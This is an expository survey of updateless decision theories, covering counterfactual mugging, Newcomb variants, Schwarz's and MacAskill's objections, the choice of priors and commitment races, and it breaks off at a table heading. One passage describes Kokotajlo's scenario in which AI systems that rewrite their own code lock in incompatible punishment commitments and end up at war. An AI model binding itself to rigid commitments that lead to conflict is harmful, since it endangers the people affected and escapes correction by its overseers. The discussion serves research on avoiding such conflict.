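In Transparent Newcomb, agents following any of the three updateless theories take one box, and agents following any of the three updateful theories take both. An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind because it is updateless, not because of logical dependence. Being updateless makes no difference in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because the twins observe nothing before they choose. As far as MacDermott and colleagues knew, they were the first to describe updateful FDT. It recommends the same choices as EDT in all three problems, but they expect the two theories to disagree about XOR blackmail.

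In Yudkowsky and Soares's original version of FDT, the agent chooses an output for its current observation, as in UDT1. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues treat the agent as choosing a whole policy, though the copies example suggests that the difference can matter.

Sources differ on whether to read UDT as evidential or causal. According to the wiki entry, Dai's agent thinks about consequences the way an EDT agent does. The entry quotes Soares's recollection that Dai doesn't endorse the causal-graph reasoning in FDT and hopes to get the right answers by conditioning, using probabilities that cover logical facts as well as empirical ones. MacDermott and colleagues accept that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but they prefer to read it as logical-causal. They note that UDT and FDT are hard to compare because neither has a formal definition.

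The theories also need different information. An EDT agent could in principle learn what it needs by watching similar agents choose and recording how they fare, and an updateless EDT agent needs the same sort of data about policies. The information for updateless CDT would come from assigning policies at random and measuring the results. FDT requires knowing how the world would differ if every instance of some source code behaved differently, and nobody knows what experiment would show this. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem". They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases like the smoking gene, which some philosophers consider poorly defined.

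### Cohesive decision theory

The philosopher Meacham (2010) arrived at a similar rule in *Binding and Its Consequences* while responding to Satan's Apple, a problem described by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece affects whether she takes infinitely many, so by the standard theories she should accept each one. She then ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

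Arntzenius and his co-authors blamed this on Eve's inability to bind herself to a plan, and didn't count it against the standard theories. Meacham disagrees, arguing that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem. He sees no reason to excuse a theory for a bad result in one problem because it does well in another, especially when other rules avoid the bad result without binding.

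His own example of such a rule is *cohesive decision theory*. A *comprehensive strategy* CS assigns an act to every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, its current utilities and the acts available. The agent ranks strategies by

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ),

where the wᵢ are possible worlds, ic stands for the agent's initial degrees of belief and iu for its initial utilities. It then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. The colon is a placeholder. If the agent conditions on following CS, the rule is evidential, and with a causal notion of supposition in its place the rule is causal.

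Some critics object that an agent should act on what it believes now, not on what it believed at first. Meacham replies that cohesive decision theory does account for what the agent has learned, because the agent's current beliefs are part of the input to the strategy, though they don't affect how strategies are ranked. The input X has the same role in UDT1.1.

In Satan's Apple, accepting only the first hundred pieces is worth almost 1. Accepting one more piece is always very slightly better, so no strategy is best. Meacham deals with such cases by allowing any choice close enough to the upper limit. McAllister's formula for UDT1.1 assumes that a best map exists.

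The main difference from UDT is that Meacham's agent chooses a strategy only for itself, not for every computation that gives the same outputs. This makes his theory closer to updateless EDT and updateless CDT. In a footnote he extends it to a "global" version, in which each strategy assigns acts to all possible agents and all agents rank these strategies by a shared objective prior. That version would coordinate separate agents as well as one agent at different times.

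The timing of the prediction still matters for the causal versions. In MacDermott and colleagues' analysis, updateless CDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem because the graph has an arrow from the agent's policy to the prediction. If the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, as in Cooper and colleagues' case, that arrow would be missing, and an updateless CDT agent would presumably take both boxes.

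Meacham admits that his rule also has odd consequences. For example, an alcoholic might like the atmosphere of her local bar but believe she will start drinking if she goes. Cohesive decision theory recommends going, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the theory ranks strategies as if she were sure to follow them. The same assumption is built into M(f, E), the probability of a history if the agent implements f. The assumption is harmless for a program that always follows f*, but it makes the advice risky for a person who might not.

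### What the procedures leave open

Almost everything in UDT depends on M, but neither Dai nor McAllister explains how to build it. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what the agent knows, such as a distant digit of π. Dai calls reasoning under it an open problem, and his post uses expected utility maximization over such facts only as a placeholder. McAllister notes that the formalism doesn't specify how much of the world-programs' source code M can inspect.

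The gap affects what the agent does. If M treats Omega's prediction as independent of what S returns, then a − b is zero in the mugging, and the agent refuses to pay even though it is fully updateless. To get the answer most people associate with UDT, the designer has to supply an M that links the prediction to the choice. The agent can't decide by running the world-programs, because they contain the agent and wouldn't produce the result it needs until it had already decided.

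A deeper difficulty is defining what it means to suppose that S returns something else. S is a fixed program, so what it returns on "tails" is a mathematical fact. If it returns "pay", the statement that it returns "refuse" is mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5, and in standard logic anything follows from such a statement. An agent that had proved it would pay could then prove both that refusing would earn it a million dollars and that refusing would earn it nothing. Conditioning doesn't avoid the problem, because P(A | x) is undefined when P(x) is zero. The agent therefore has to remain uncertain about its own output until it has decided. Kosoy's approach replaces M with hypotheses about the agent's surroundings that the agent can learn from experience.

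Some decision problems have no consistent outcome for certain policies. In one version of Transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills box B if and only if it expects the agent to actually take one box. If an agent's policy is to take one box when B is empty and both when B is full, every prediction about it would be wrong, so M couldn't assign it any history in which the predictor is accurate. Meacham bars such agents from his version of the problem. The full-box version avoids this difficulty because the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which every policy specifies.

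The last difficulty is the amount of computation the search requires. With k possible outputs and n possible inputs, there are kⁿ maps from inputs to outputs. An agent that observes ten yes-or-no facts and then takes one of two actions has 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ maps, a number with 309 digits. A UDT1 agent would compare only two outputs for the input it received. Dai described UDT1 as a brute-force search only for simplicity and expected a real system to need something cleverer. In ordinary problems, the agent can find the best policy by choosing separately for each input, but this can fail when a prediction depends on several of its responses at once.

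## Should an agent keep to the plan once it knows the outcome?

After tails, an updateless agent gives Omega $100 knowing it will get nothing in return. Both sides of the debate agree that binding itself before the toss would have been worthwhile, but they disagree about whether that gives the agent any reason to pay once the coin has landed.

### The case for paying

The simplest argument for paying is that agents who would pay do better on average. If a thousand such agents each play once, about 500 lose $100 and about 500 win $10,000, while a thousand agents who would refuse neither gain nor lose anything.

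An agent that follows its own best plan also doesn't need contracts, so it never has to pay for one. It does just as well when it first hears of a problem after the forecast.

In a symmetric version of the mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. A refuser can answer in the original mugging that the payers who saw tails have lost a bet they never agreed to make, but that answer fails here.

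| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

However the coin lands, an agent that pays on both faces ends with $9,900 and one that refuses on both ends with nothing. But refusing on the face it sees saves the agent $100, whatever it would have done on the other face. An agent that treats its other response as fixed therefore refuses whichever way the coin lands. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two versions of the same agent, though only one version actually gets to choose.

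An EDT agent might pay here without being updateless. If paying on tails raises by more than one percentage point the probability that the agent would have paid on heads, paying has the higher expected value. The agent may not see such a link, though, since its two versions observe different things. In the original mugging the link wouldn't help, because after tails there is nothing left to win.

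The symmetric game shows that ignoring the other face of the coin can guarantee that an agent loses money, but it doesn't quite show that the agent should pay in the original game. An agent could, without inconsistency, pay only when each version stands to gain from the other's payment, although this rule looks made up to fit the case.

### A dollar to avoid ruin

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone whose secret would ruin them if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to be in such a position again. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) refuses, because blackmailers seldom approach people who would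 refuse. Schwarz calls refusing insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

A defender replied in the comments that FDT agents don't always refuse to pay, and that their choice depends on what kind of mistakes the blackmailer makes. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 and ruin would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay, and has a probability e of approaching a given person who would refuse. Paying then costs $1 and refusing costs an average of e × $1,000,000, so the agent refuses only if e is below one in a million. If the demand were $99,000, it would refuse whenever e was below 9.9%.

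Schwarz accepts that the price can matter, but correctly replies that an accurate enough blackmailer still produces the verdict he objects to. At an error rate of one in ten million, refusing costs ten cents on average and paying costs a dollar, so an updateless agent refuses. The rare refuser who still receives the demand loses everything for the sake of $1. No further fact about blackmailers would settle whether that refusal is rational, and Schwarz himself says that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

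A case from the same discussion has ordinary stakes. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out what FDT would recommend he do on Friday. If the answer had been to keep the money, she would have given him only $10. Fred has the $20 in his wallet, and Alice can't take any of it. An FDT agent hands over the $9, since ending up with $11 is better than $10. The case has the same structure as Transparent Newcomb, but without a million dollars to make the generous choice look attractive. Schwarz thinks it supports his side.

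### Whether success can be the standard

Defenders of updatelessness often say that their agents end up richer. Schwarz grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test compares how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. CDT agents usually win by that test. Someone who has received the blackmailer's demand does far better by paying, and someone standing in front of two transparent boxes does $1,000 better by taking both. Schwarz admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

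Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that success can be the standard, provided one first specifies what is being tested. A pharmacist testing a drug varies the drug and holds other influences fixed. A decision theorist can run the same kind of experiment in thought, varying either acts or decision theories. If it varies acts, everything an act can't cause stays fixed, including the contents of the boxes, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If it varies decision theories, it begins when an agent could adopt a theory, so the forecast is one of the effects of adopting it. One-boxers then end up with far more money, whether box B is open or closed.

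Once the experiment is fixed, the payoffs can be calculated. People still disagree about what the experiment should vary, because they disagree about what "rational" means. Greene varies theories because it would be odd if, among agents with equal abilities, beliefs and luck, some did worse because they were rational. Someone who thinks rationality is about acts can accept that rational agents sometimes do worse for that reason.

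Schwarz also objects that somebody might punish FDT agents by offering them only bad options, in which case an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Greene excludes such cases, just as deaths wouldn't count against a flu drug if someone poisoned every patient who took it. A fair test may reward or punish agents for what they do, or for what a predictor expects them to do, but not for the theory they use to decide. Newcomb's problem is a fair test because the predictor rewards one-boxing regardless of the reasoning behind it.

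This standard doesn't support everything an updateless agent might do. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect the forecast. Greene says such an experiment tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality. He also suspects no theory does best in every fair problem.

Schwarz's own counterexample, Procreation, depends on roughly this kind of forecast. An agent knows that having children would make it miserable, but it would rather be miserable than not exist. It has reason to believe its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably never have been born. So an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and content.

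Some commenters replied that the story is inconsistent, because the father's own existence must have depended on his choice in the same way, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason. Schwarz answers that the agent only needs some reason to believe its father was in the same position. Another commenter objected that the two agents don't face the same options, since the FDT agent's alternative to misery is never having lived. Which theory does better then depends on whom one counts. Among people who exist, the CDT agents are happier. If the count includes people who would never have been born, FDT has a benefit to weigh against the misery, since its agents get to live.

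The example also assumes that the agent treats its father's choice as depending on its own and does not treat its own existence as settled. Only the second assumption is part of being updateless, so the conclusion might not apply to an updateless agent that chooses a policy for itself alone.

Schwarz would instead get the benefits of cooperation by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent that cares as much about its twin's prison sentence as its own has no reason to testify, and one that is too proud to pay blackmailers will seldom be blackmailed. He would build that kind of agent for a world like ours. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't trouble him because he thinks such problems practically never arise. A defender complained that this approach confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for reaching them. Changing the agent's goals also does little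 for counterfactual mugging, where only Omega gains from the payment.

### A predictor that rewards refusal

Suppose a second predictor makes no request and gives $10,000 to any agent that would refuse Omega's demand after tails, and nothing to an agent that would pay. Among agents that meet only this predictor, those that would refuse are certain to end up $10,000 richer than those that would pay. Greene's test for fairness doesn't exclude this case, since the reward depends on what the agent would do and not on its decision theory.

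Let p be the probability that the agent meets the second predictor rather than Omega. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and one of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying $2,475.

An updateless agent can't reply that the other predictor stops mattering once Omega appears and the agent knows which one it has met. It still has to consider how likely each predictor was under its prior, just as it still considers heads after seeing tails.

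A better reply is that the agent's policy can be more specific. If the second predictor asks what the agent would do if it knew about both predictors, the agent can refuse in that situation and still pay when it has heard only of Omega. The reply fails if the second predictor asks about exactly the situation the agent is in.

The dispute is partly factual, because it depends on which predictors exist and how often agents meet them. In Parfit's hitchhiker, we have reason to expect more predictors who reward willingness to pay than predictors who punish it, because the driver wants the $1,000 and gains by finding passengers who will pay. Omega, however, gives away far more than it collects, and neither it nor a predictor with the opposite policy has an obvious motive.

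### The best policy and the best act

The two sides may be answering different questions. In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that FDT isn't a rival to CDT and EDT in the way its supporters claim. A causal theorist can assess policies and characters as well as acts, and can say that it is best to be someone who refuses blackmail and also best to pay when the demand comes.

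His example, Bomb, makes the gap between the two as wide as possible. An agent must take one of two open boxes. It can see that the left box contains a bomb, which will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is safe but has a small cost. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there if and only if it predicted that the agent would take the right box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Nobody else is left in the universe, so the agent's choice can't affect its reputation or any later dealings.

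An FDT agent takes the left box. A policy of taking the right box always costs c. A policy of taking the left box does no harm unless the predictor errs, so its expected loss is D/10²⁴, where D is how bad it is to burn to death. Unless D is more than a trillion trillion times c, the left box is the better policy. Defenders point out that nearly all agents with this policy find no bomb and pay nothing, but the agent in the story has found one and could avoid it by taking the right box.

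If policies and acts are judged separately, both sides can be right, since taking the left box is the best policy and taking the right box is the best act. Demski argues against this view. He distinguishes a *decision point*, which consists of a state of belief and the available actions, from a *decision problem*, which specifies what happens to an agent given its whole way of deciding. Someone giving advice may need only the decision point, but a designer needs the decision problem because some agents can't end up in some situations. For example, with a perfect predictor, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing box B full never sees it full.

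The same goes for the smoking gene. A CDT agent that understands itself knows it will smoke whether or not it has the gene, so it can't believe the statistics about smokers apply to it. Demski thinks it's unfair to fault a theory for how it performs in a problem that gives the agent false beliefs. He wants problems to be *calibrated*, meaning the agent's beliefs match what happens to agents who decide as it does.

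Demski's weaker calibration condition lets a predictor imagine the agent seeing something that never happens. In every problem that meets this condition, an updateless agent with the right prior gets the best average result. Under a stricter condition, even an imagined agent must know that it may be imaginary, and updateful agents can then often do as well. Demski leans towards the weaker condition because it covers more problems, but he thinks both have some merit. He also sees the updateless agent's need for a prior as a disadvantage, since CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs.

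His other argument is that decisions made at different times belong to one agent because they share a purpose, much as a heart and a set of teeth belong to one animal partly because they serve the same ends. Good advice therefore shouldn't set those decisions against one another. Separating the best act from the best policy sets them in conflict, because the agent would then pay in advance to stop its later self from taking the best act.

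But Demski allows an exception for agents that care only about what happens in the actual world. Such an agent learns what it cares about when it finds out how the coin landed. The version that sees heads and the version that sees tails then have different goals, so the one that sees tails can refuse without working against its own. The argument therefore works against refusers who say they want the same thing before and after the toss, but not against these agents.

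### Resolutions and commitments

Some philosophers have sought a position between choosing afresh every time and always following the ex ante plan. Edward McClennen's *resolute chooser* decides on the best plan when it sees a problem coming, and later follows that plan because it resolved to. Greene compares this to dropping an anchor, because the agent keeps judging the plan as of the moment it made the resolution. A resolute chooser who hears about Newcomb's problem before the forecast is made resolves to take one box, and does. If it first learns of the forecast when the boxes are already in front of it, it has made no resolution and takes both, as a CDT agent would.

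David Gauthier first held that an agent should follow any plan that was best at some earlier time, which leaves open how early that time may be. He later narrowed the rule, so that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The narrower rule separates cases that the updateless view treats alike. The hitchhiker should pay the driver, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than dying in the desert. An agent that resolved to pay Omega should keep its $100 after tails, because without the plan it would have lost nothing. Likewise, if someone vows never to pay blackmailers and is blackmailed anyway, they should pay the $1.

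Another proposal keeps CDT or EDT as the account of rational choice and treats the updateless verdicts as commitments to one's past self. A person makes one blanket commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If the coin lands tails, they pay Omega out of loyalty to that commitment, and they can do so while agreeing with Schwarz that paying is irrational.

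The table shows how these views differ. In the last column, the agent first hears of the mugging after the coin has landed.

| View | Parfit's driver, after a promise | Mugging, after resolving to pay | Mugging, without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Gauthier's later rule | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Resolute choice | pay | pay | refuse |
| Blanket commitment, made earlier | pay | pay | pay |
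| Updateless choice | pay | pay | pay |

Someone who made the blanket commitment in time acts exactly as an updateless agent would, so the only dispute is whether to call that behaviour rational. But an updateless agent pays even if it never thought about commitments before Omega arrived, whereas on the commitment reading such an agent has no commitment to keep. If the forecast was made before the commitment, the commitment reading also faces the same problem as "son of CDT".

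Whether people can bind themselves this way is a question of fact, and probably one of degree. Most people can decide at night to get up early and then do it. It is much less clear that anyone could pick up a bomb because an earlier self would have wanted them to.

### When a causal reasoner follows the same plan

An agent might also reach the updateless answer by suspecting that it is the predictor's simulation, as in the version of Newcomb's problem where even a CDT agent takes one box. Cooper and colleagues first study this idea with predictors that are easy to model. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is only 75% accurate. It might toss a coin, simulate the agent on tails, and fill box B at random on heads. There is always one real agent, and half the time there is also a simulated one, so there are 1.5 agents on average. If the agent spreads its belief evenly over these expected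 copies, it assigns a probability of one third to being the simulation. Its expected gain from taking one box instead of two is then ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667.

Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000. This is exactly 1.5 times the gain the CDT agent calculated. The two gains are related because, when the agent weights each copy it might be by the expected number of such copies, the causal effect of one choice is proportional to the effect of a small change in the whole policy. No small change improves the best policy, so the CDT agent has no reason to depart from it.

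The method extends to other people or predictors whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, even if they run no simulations. The exact conditions depend on how the probability of their actions varies with the probabilities in the agent's policy:

- If the dependence is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients, the agent can model it exactly as a rule applied to a fixed number of simulated choices.
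- If it is merely continuous, the agent can approximate it with more and more simulations, and some sequence of policies that CDT accepts in the approximations approaches the ex ante optimum.
- If it is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere, the agent can assign suitable beliefs without modelling any simulations, and CDT accepts the ex ante optimal policy itself.

However, CDT may accept other policies too. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Theodora has to cooperate on two separate occasions, with no memory of the first. Theodora's chance of cooperating each time depends on Dorothea's. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 to her. CDT accepts this policy, but it also accepts always defecting, worth about 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36, which is her worst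 possible policy, worth about 1.68. A CDT agent that expects to follow any one of these three policies sees nothing to gain by deviating from it.

The result also has limits, because the dependence can jump, as when a predictor rewards only agents that are certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, CDT rejects the ex ante optimal policy under every reasonable assignment of beliefs. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, expects its choice to influence what that copy does, and gives no probability to situations that can't occur. They also assume that the other parties randomize independently each time they act, and show that they can't drop this assumption.

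The result also holds for agents that make different observations, but only if the agent considers that it might be something that doesn't share its observations. Otherwise, giving twins shoes of different colours could be enough to break the link between them.

Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads, Omega makes its forecast by simulating an agent that sees tails. An agent that sees tails is then equally likely to be real or simulated. Paying is worth as much to it as it was before the toss, so a CDT agent pays. But it pays because it isn't sure that the coin landed tails. Nesov's problem stipulates that the agent is sure, so this argument gives it no reason to pay.

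## Which prior an updateless agent should use

An updateless agent pays Omega after tails because its prior gives heads a probability of one half. If the prior had given heads a probability below about 1%, the agent would have refused. Because the agent never revises its prior, a mistake in it can affect decisions for as long as the agent exists.

### What evidence can and can't correct

Updateless agents respond to evidence, as in the umbrella decision and Dai's urn problem. In these problems, the weight their prior gives to worlds that the evidence rules out does not affect their choice, because nothing in those worlds depends on how they respond.

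The weight does matter if someone in another world rewards the agent for what it would do in this one. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a prior that gives the agent a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living in Lizard World, where the lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. Suppose the lizards, like the predictor that rewards refusal, pay a reward R to any agent that would refuse Omega on Earth. With even odds, the agent refuses if R is more than $4,950, even after fifty years on Earth without seeing a lizard. If the prior gave Lizard World only a one-in-a-million chance, a reward of $5 billion would still be enough to make the agent refuse.

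A designer could give Lizard World no weight, but an agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in needs a broad prior. The Solomonoff prior, for example, gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate. These include Lizard World and countless others in which somebody cares what the agent does on Earth. Some of these beings would reward the agent for paying and others for refusing, but nothing guarantees that the incentives cancel out.

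Dai has objected that updateful agents have the same problem. A Bayesian could believe that a god who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and no evidence gathered in life would shake that belief. But an updateful agent has this problem only with hypotheses that fit what it has seen, while an updateless agent also has it with hypotheses that its observations have refuted.

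This can even stop an agent from learning what it ought to value. Suppose its prior is split evenly between a world where only puppies have value and one where only rainbows do, and it finds out which world it is in before it makes anything. Puppies are worth 90 where they have value, and rainbows, which are easier to make, are worth 100. The last column of the table differs only in assuming that the true hypothesis's values also apply to what the agent would have made in the other world.

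| Policy | Expected value if only the actual world counts | Expected value if both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what has value in the world it finds | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, the agent acts on the evidence, but in the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that it lives in the puppy world.

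### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Omega can run the same game with a mathematical fact. If the trillionth digit of pi is odd, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had it been odd. To show that it didn't pick a convenient digit, Omega can let the agent choose the position before telling it about the game. To an agent that hasn't calculated the digit, odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as before. Suppose the agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is odd.

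A real coin could have landed heads, but the digit could never have been even, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have known this from the start. Its prior would give odd a probability of 1, so it would refuse without updating. The digit works as a coin only for an agent that hasn't finished thinking, and such an agent's "prior" is whatever it believed at some stage of its thinking. The agent can ignore the calculation without forgetting the answer if it chooses its policy using the probabilities from that earlier stage and treats the digit as one more input to the policy.

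It is hard to say at which stage the agent should fix its plan. If it does so after working out the digit, it refuses to pay. If it does so too early, it may not yet understand that Omega's forecast depends on its own response, and then it has no reason to pay either. Working out the best policy also takes calculation, so the agent learns mathematical facts while choosing. The first decimal of pi is 1, and few people would hand over $100 because they once didn't know that, even though by a small child's beliefs the bet would have been as good as one on the trillionth digit.

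### What ignoring information costs

Martín Soto, who has worked on these questions with Demski, argues that every agent faces a trade-off in choosing whether to let its actions depend on a fact. Doing so lets the agent use the fact, but it also lets others exploit that dependence.

Suppose a quiz host offers $1,000 for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even. Knowing the digit is worth $500 more than guessing. But if the agent also lets this knowledge decide how it answers Omega, it gives up a policy worth $4,950. An agent that can foresee both situations can get both benefits with a single policy that uses the digit for the quiz and ignores it for Omega. Soto's trade-off matters when the agent can't foresee where a fact will help and where it will hurt, which he thinks is the usual situation.

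Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use. If the later decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit that dependence too, and if it doesn't, the agent has in effect decided beforehand, as an updateless agent would.

Yudkowsky disagrees with this description of updatelessness. He says an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. Updatelessness therefore stops information from doing harm, unless somebody punishes the agent merely for having learned something, even though doing so leaves them worse off.

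Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. He restates the trade-off as a question about which actions should depend on which facts, and says that no rule answers it for every prior. This seems right. Yudkowsky's reply shows that information does no harm judged by the agent's own prior, but the reply doesn't help an agent whose prior is badly wrong about when it is dangerous to let actions depend on facts.

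### Racing to commit first

The trade-off becomes worse when several agents face it at once. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses payoffs of 0 for driving on while the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone and −10 for a crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash. But an opponent who knows this will drive on, so each driver would like to be the first to commit to driving on, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

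Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences have this motive in general. They give in to credible threats, and they make threats when they expect others to give in. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so they have a reason to do it early, in terms of how much they have thought rather than clock time. An agent that has thought about its opponent for long enough to predict a commitment is in the same position as one that has seen it, so it is tempted to commit before it has thought much.

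Suppose each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed to driving on, and expects the other to give way to a commitment otherwise. Committing then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Waiting means losing 1, because the other driver will then drive on. So both drivers commit, and each loses 10.

Kokotajlo worries about AI systems that can bind themselves by rewriting their own code. In his example, two of them resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two formulas for a fair division, and they can give different answers. When the systems meet years later, their resolutions lock them into a war. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself. The Center on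 Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, thinks such abilities could let two systems each promise to cooperate if the other has made the same promise, but could also let them lock in incompatible demands.

Yudkowsky thinks only foolish agents get caught in these races. Suppose two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. One demands $6, and the other considers $5 fair. If the second person accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the first person's expected payoff is slightly less than $5, however early or firmly they made the demand.

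However, this doesn't prevent conflict when people disagree about what is fair. If both sincerely think they deserve $6, each accepts the other's demand with a probability a little below 2/3, so more than a third of such demands leave both with nothing. Dai has thought about the problem since 2009 and still doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for this one game into a general decision theory.

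### Partial and open-minded updatelessness

An agent can update on some facts and ignore others. With three facts p, q and r, it can choose any of eight sets of facts to ignore. Ignoring p and q is more updateless than ignoring p alone, but ignoring p is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring q, so these rules can't all be ranked from least to most updateless. Since no agent can list every fact it might come across, in practice it would adopt a program that sorts facts, as they arrive, into those to update on and those to ignore. Working out how the program would sort them can reveal something the agent would have preferred to ignore.

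If the rule tells the agent to ignore the coin, the agent pays every time Omega asks for money over the same toss, but if the rule lets it update on the coin, it always refuses. The agent still needs a prior to decide which rule to adopt.

Macé and colleagues consider a different defect in a prior: the agent may never have thought of some possibility. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a perfect predictor that moves first. As far as she knows, every predictor is "normal" and will swerve if it foresees that she would drive on whatever it does, so she plans to drive on. Then the predictor drives straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors may be crazy and never swerve.

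A *closed-minded* updateless agent sticks to its plan, while an *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of crazy predictors. It then follows whichever policy is best under this revised prior and consistent with its past actions. This differs from conditioning because Alice doesn't count the oncoming car as evidence that the predictor is crazy.

Let p be the probability that her revised prior gives to a crazy predictor. If she drives on whatever the predictor does, her expected loss is 10p. If she swerves when the predictor drives on, she loses 1 with either kind of predictor, so she swerves if p is above 1/10. For example, if she gives the two kinds equal probability, her expected loss is 1 if she swerves and 5 if she drives on.

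A normal predictor can exploit this by driving on to make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then loses 1, while a closed-minded agent would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues also describe an agent that keeps its old plan whenever a revision would make it exploitable, but that agent crashes if the predictor really is crazy. They show that no rule can always be both ex ante optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer to accept the exploitation.

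They leave open how an agent should set the revised prior. One suggestion is to scale down the old probabilities proportionally to make room for the new possibility, but discovering a possibility can also change how likely the old ones look relative to each other.

An agent that had never imagined Omega's game would add the game to its prior when it heard about it, still treating the coin as fair, and would pay after tails. If Omega came back every week about the same toss, the agent would pay every week, because it would already have considered that the coin could land tails. Adding newly conceived possibilities to the prior also doesn't remove the lizards if the agent had thought of them from the start.

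### Demski's learning principles

The LessWrong wiki's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) uses the name more broadly, for theories that allow some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence. Demski's case for such a theory begins with the repeated mugging. A coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. Under the prior, paying each week has an expected value of $4,950, so a fully updateless agent never stops paying. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

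He proposes two conditions that an agent might satisfy. P₀ is the agent's prior, and Pₙ is what P₀ would become if the agent conditioned on everything it had observed up to time n.

- *Learning-UDT:* for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ.
- *Eventual Learning:* at each time t, the agent obeys UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases monotonically without bound.

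Learning-UDT includes the case n = 0, so the agent's later decisions must be best by its original prior as well as by every updated version of it. This is possible if Omega tosses a new coin each week, because old tosses carry no information about new ones, and paying is eventually best by P₀, P₁ and all the rest. If Omega instead keeps using the result of a single toss, paying is always best by P₀ but refusing is best by any Pₙ updated on that toss, so no agent can satisfy the condition. The condition doesn't constrain the agent's choice in a single mugging, since it restricts only what the agent does after some unspecified time.

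Under Eventual Learning, the agent's prior includes more and more of its past, usually after a delay. Suppose f(t) is t/2, rounded down, and Omega tosses a coin in week 100. The agent then uses P₅₀, which doesn't include the toss, so it pays. If Omega keeps asking about this toss, the agent pays in weeks 100 to 199, losing $10,000 in all, and refuses from week 200, when its prior first includes the result. If Omega instead tosses a new coin each week, the agent always pays, because its prior never includes the latest toss. The agent also stops caring about lizards once its prior includes enough evidence that it lives on Earth.

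| Rule | One mugging | New coin every week | Same coin every week |
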